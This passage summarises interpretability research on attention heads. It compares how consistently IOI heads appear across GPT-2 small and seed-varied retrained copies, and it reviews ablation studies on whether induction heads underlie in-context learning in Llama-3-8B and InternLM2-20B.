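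stability of head h = average over other copies of [ max over heads h′ in the same layer of sim(h, h′) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two heads' attention weights, averaged over a set of prompts. It is 1 if the patterns are identical apart from an overall scale. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5.

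GPT-2 small's main induction heads are in layers 5 to 7, so they may be among the heads that vary most between copies. But the score compares whole attention patterns, so two heads could respond to repetition in the same way and still score as different because their attention differs on the rest of the prompt. Bali and colleagues found that adding a form of weight decay, which discourages large weights, made heads considerably more alike across copies. How well a list of heads carries over therefore depends partly on the training method.

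*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the roles of heads more directly, across OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five public models of the same architecture that Stanford researchers trained with different seeds. All six models solve IOI with about 99% accuracy or better.

The researchers paired sentences that differed only in which name was repeated, so the two had different right answers. They replaced the outputs of some heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs from the other sentence, and counted a success if this made the other sentence's answer more likely than the original one. For each model, they looked for the smallest set of heads for which this succeeded more than 90% of the time.

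| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 7% | 47% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42% | 96% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 38% | 91% | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 48% | 98% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31% | 91% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29% | 96% | 8.7, 9.0 |

The three heads in OpenAI's model are all S-inhibition heads in the published IOI circuit. In each of the other five models, two heads are enough, one in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. A list of heads from the published circuit would therefore be a poor guide to the retrained models.

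OpenAI's model differs from the others in more than its seed, however. The Stanford researchers used a public imitation of OpenAI's training text and scaled attention scores differently in each layer. The results are fairly similar among the five models that differ only in seed. With a threshold of 95% instead of 90%, seeds 49 and 343 need a third head and the other three still need two, but this reflects a range of success rates from about 91% to 98%, not a sharp difference in mechanism.

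The experiment also provides little evidence about induction heads, because He and colleagues replaced outputs only at the last token, while heads 5.5 and 6.9 act in IOI at the second "John". There may be no published version of the experiment for repeated tokens, although the models are public and the prompts are easy to generate. Until someone runs it, the effect of removing heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 is known for only one trained network, and a retrained copy might behave more like GPT-2 medium.

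### Learning from examples in a prompt

Researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two things, which makes it harder to judge how much induction heads explain. Olsson and colleagues used it to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The term more often means few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model completes a new one. If a news story repeats a surname five times, induction can help the model predict the later occurrences without learning any task.

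Olsson and colleagues looked at one prompt with examples of an abstract classification task and saw induction heads attend to earlier instances of the right label. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) point out that Olsson and colleagues didn't test whether the heads caused the right answer. Crosbie and Shutova tested this in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B.

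They scored every head on 50 random tokens repeated four times, then mean-ablated the 1% or 3% with the highest scores. For Llama-3-8B, that is about 10 or 31 of its 1,024 heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

Some of their tasks used made-up labels, so the model couldn't rely on what the labels normally mean. In one, the label was "Foo" for letter sequences such as "X H X H" and "Bar" for random letters. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing would score 50%.

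| Task | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

The effects were smaller in InternLM2-20B. Removing the 3% of its heads with the highest induction scores lowered accuracy on repeated letters from 88.1% to 72.5%, while removing random heads lowered it to 84.1%.

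Crosbie and Shutova also kept the heads but blocked only the attention that induction would predict, from each token to the tokens that came after earlier tokens of the same category. For the letter task, the categories were limited to labels, colons and line breaks. With 3% of Llama-3-8B's heads blocked in this way, accuracy fell to 58.7% on repeated letters and 82.2% on word pairs. These drops are about 80% and 60% as large as those from removing the heads entirely. Much of the heads' contribution therefore seems to depend on this attention pattern.

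The results on real language tasks were more mixed. When the task was to judge whether sentences are subjective, removing the 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 63.8% of the improvement that ten examples provide, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a hate-speech task, removing induction heads reduced this improvement no more than removing random heads did.

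Exact copying can't explain the made-up-label results. Each answer comes right after a colon, and the earlier colons come before "Foo" about as often as "Bar", so a head that matched only the colon would do no better than guessing. The heads that copy exact repeats in Llama-3-8B must therefore also match more abstract patterns, or help other heads to do so. The standard repeated-token task doesn't test abstract matching in GPT-2 small, so a high induction score there is no evidence that a head can do it.

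Yin and Steinhardt argued in 2025 that most few-shot learning depends on function-vector heads instead. The output of these heads represents the task the examples illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word, and adding it to a prompt without examples can make a model perform the task. Crosbie and Shutova's results don't rule this out. Crosbie and Shutova chose heads only by their attention on repeated tokens, so some of the heads they removed may also have been function-vector heads, and comparing with the removal of random heads is a weak control for that. They also acknowledge that removing one set of heads can't rule out contributions from other mechanisms.

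The two positions are compatible if induction heads are necessary for some few-shot tasks but function-vector heads contribute more overall. GPT-2 small's results on repeated tokens can't show how much each kind of head contributes, because the model can do the task entirely by copying, without identifying what a set of examples has in common.
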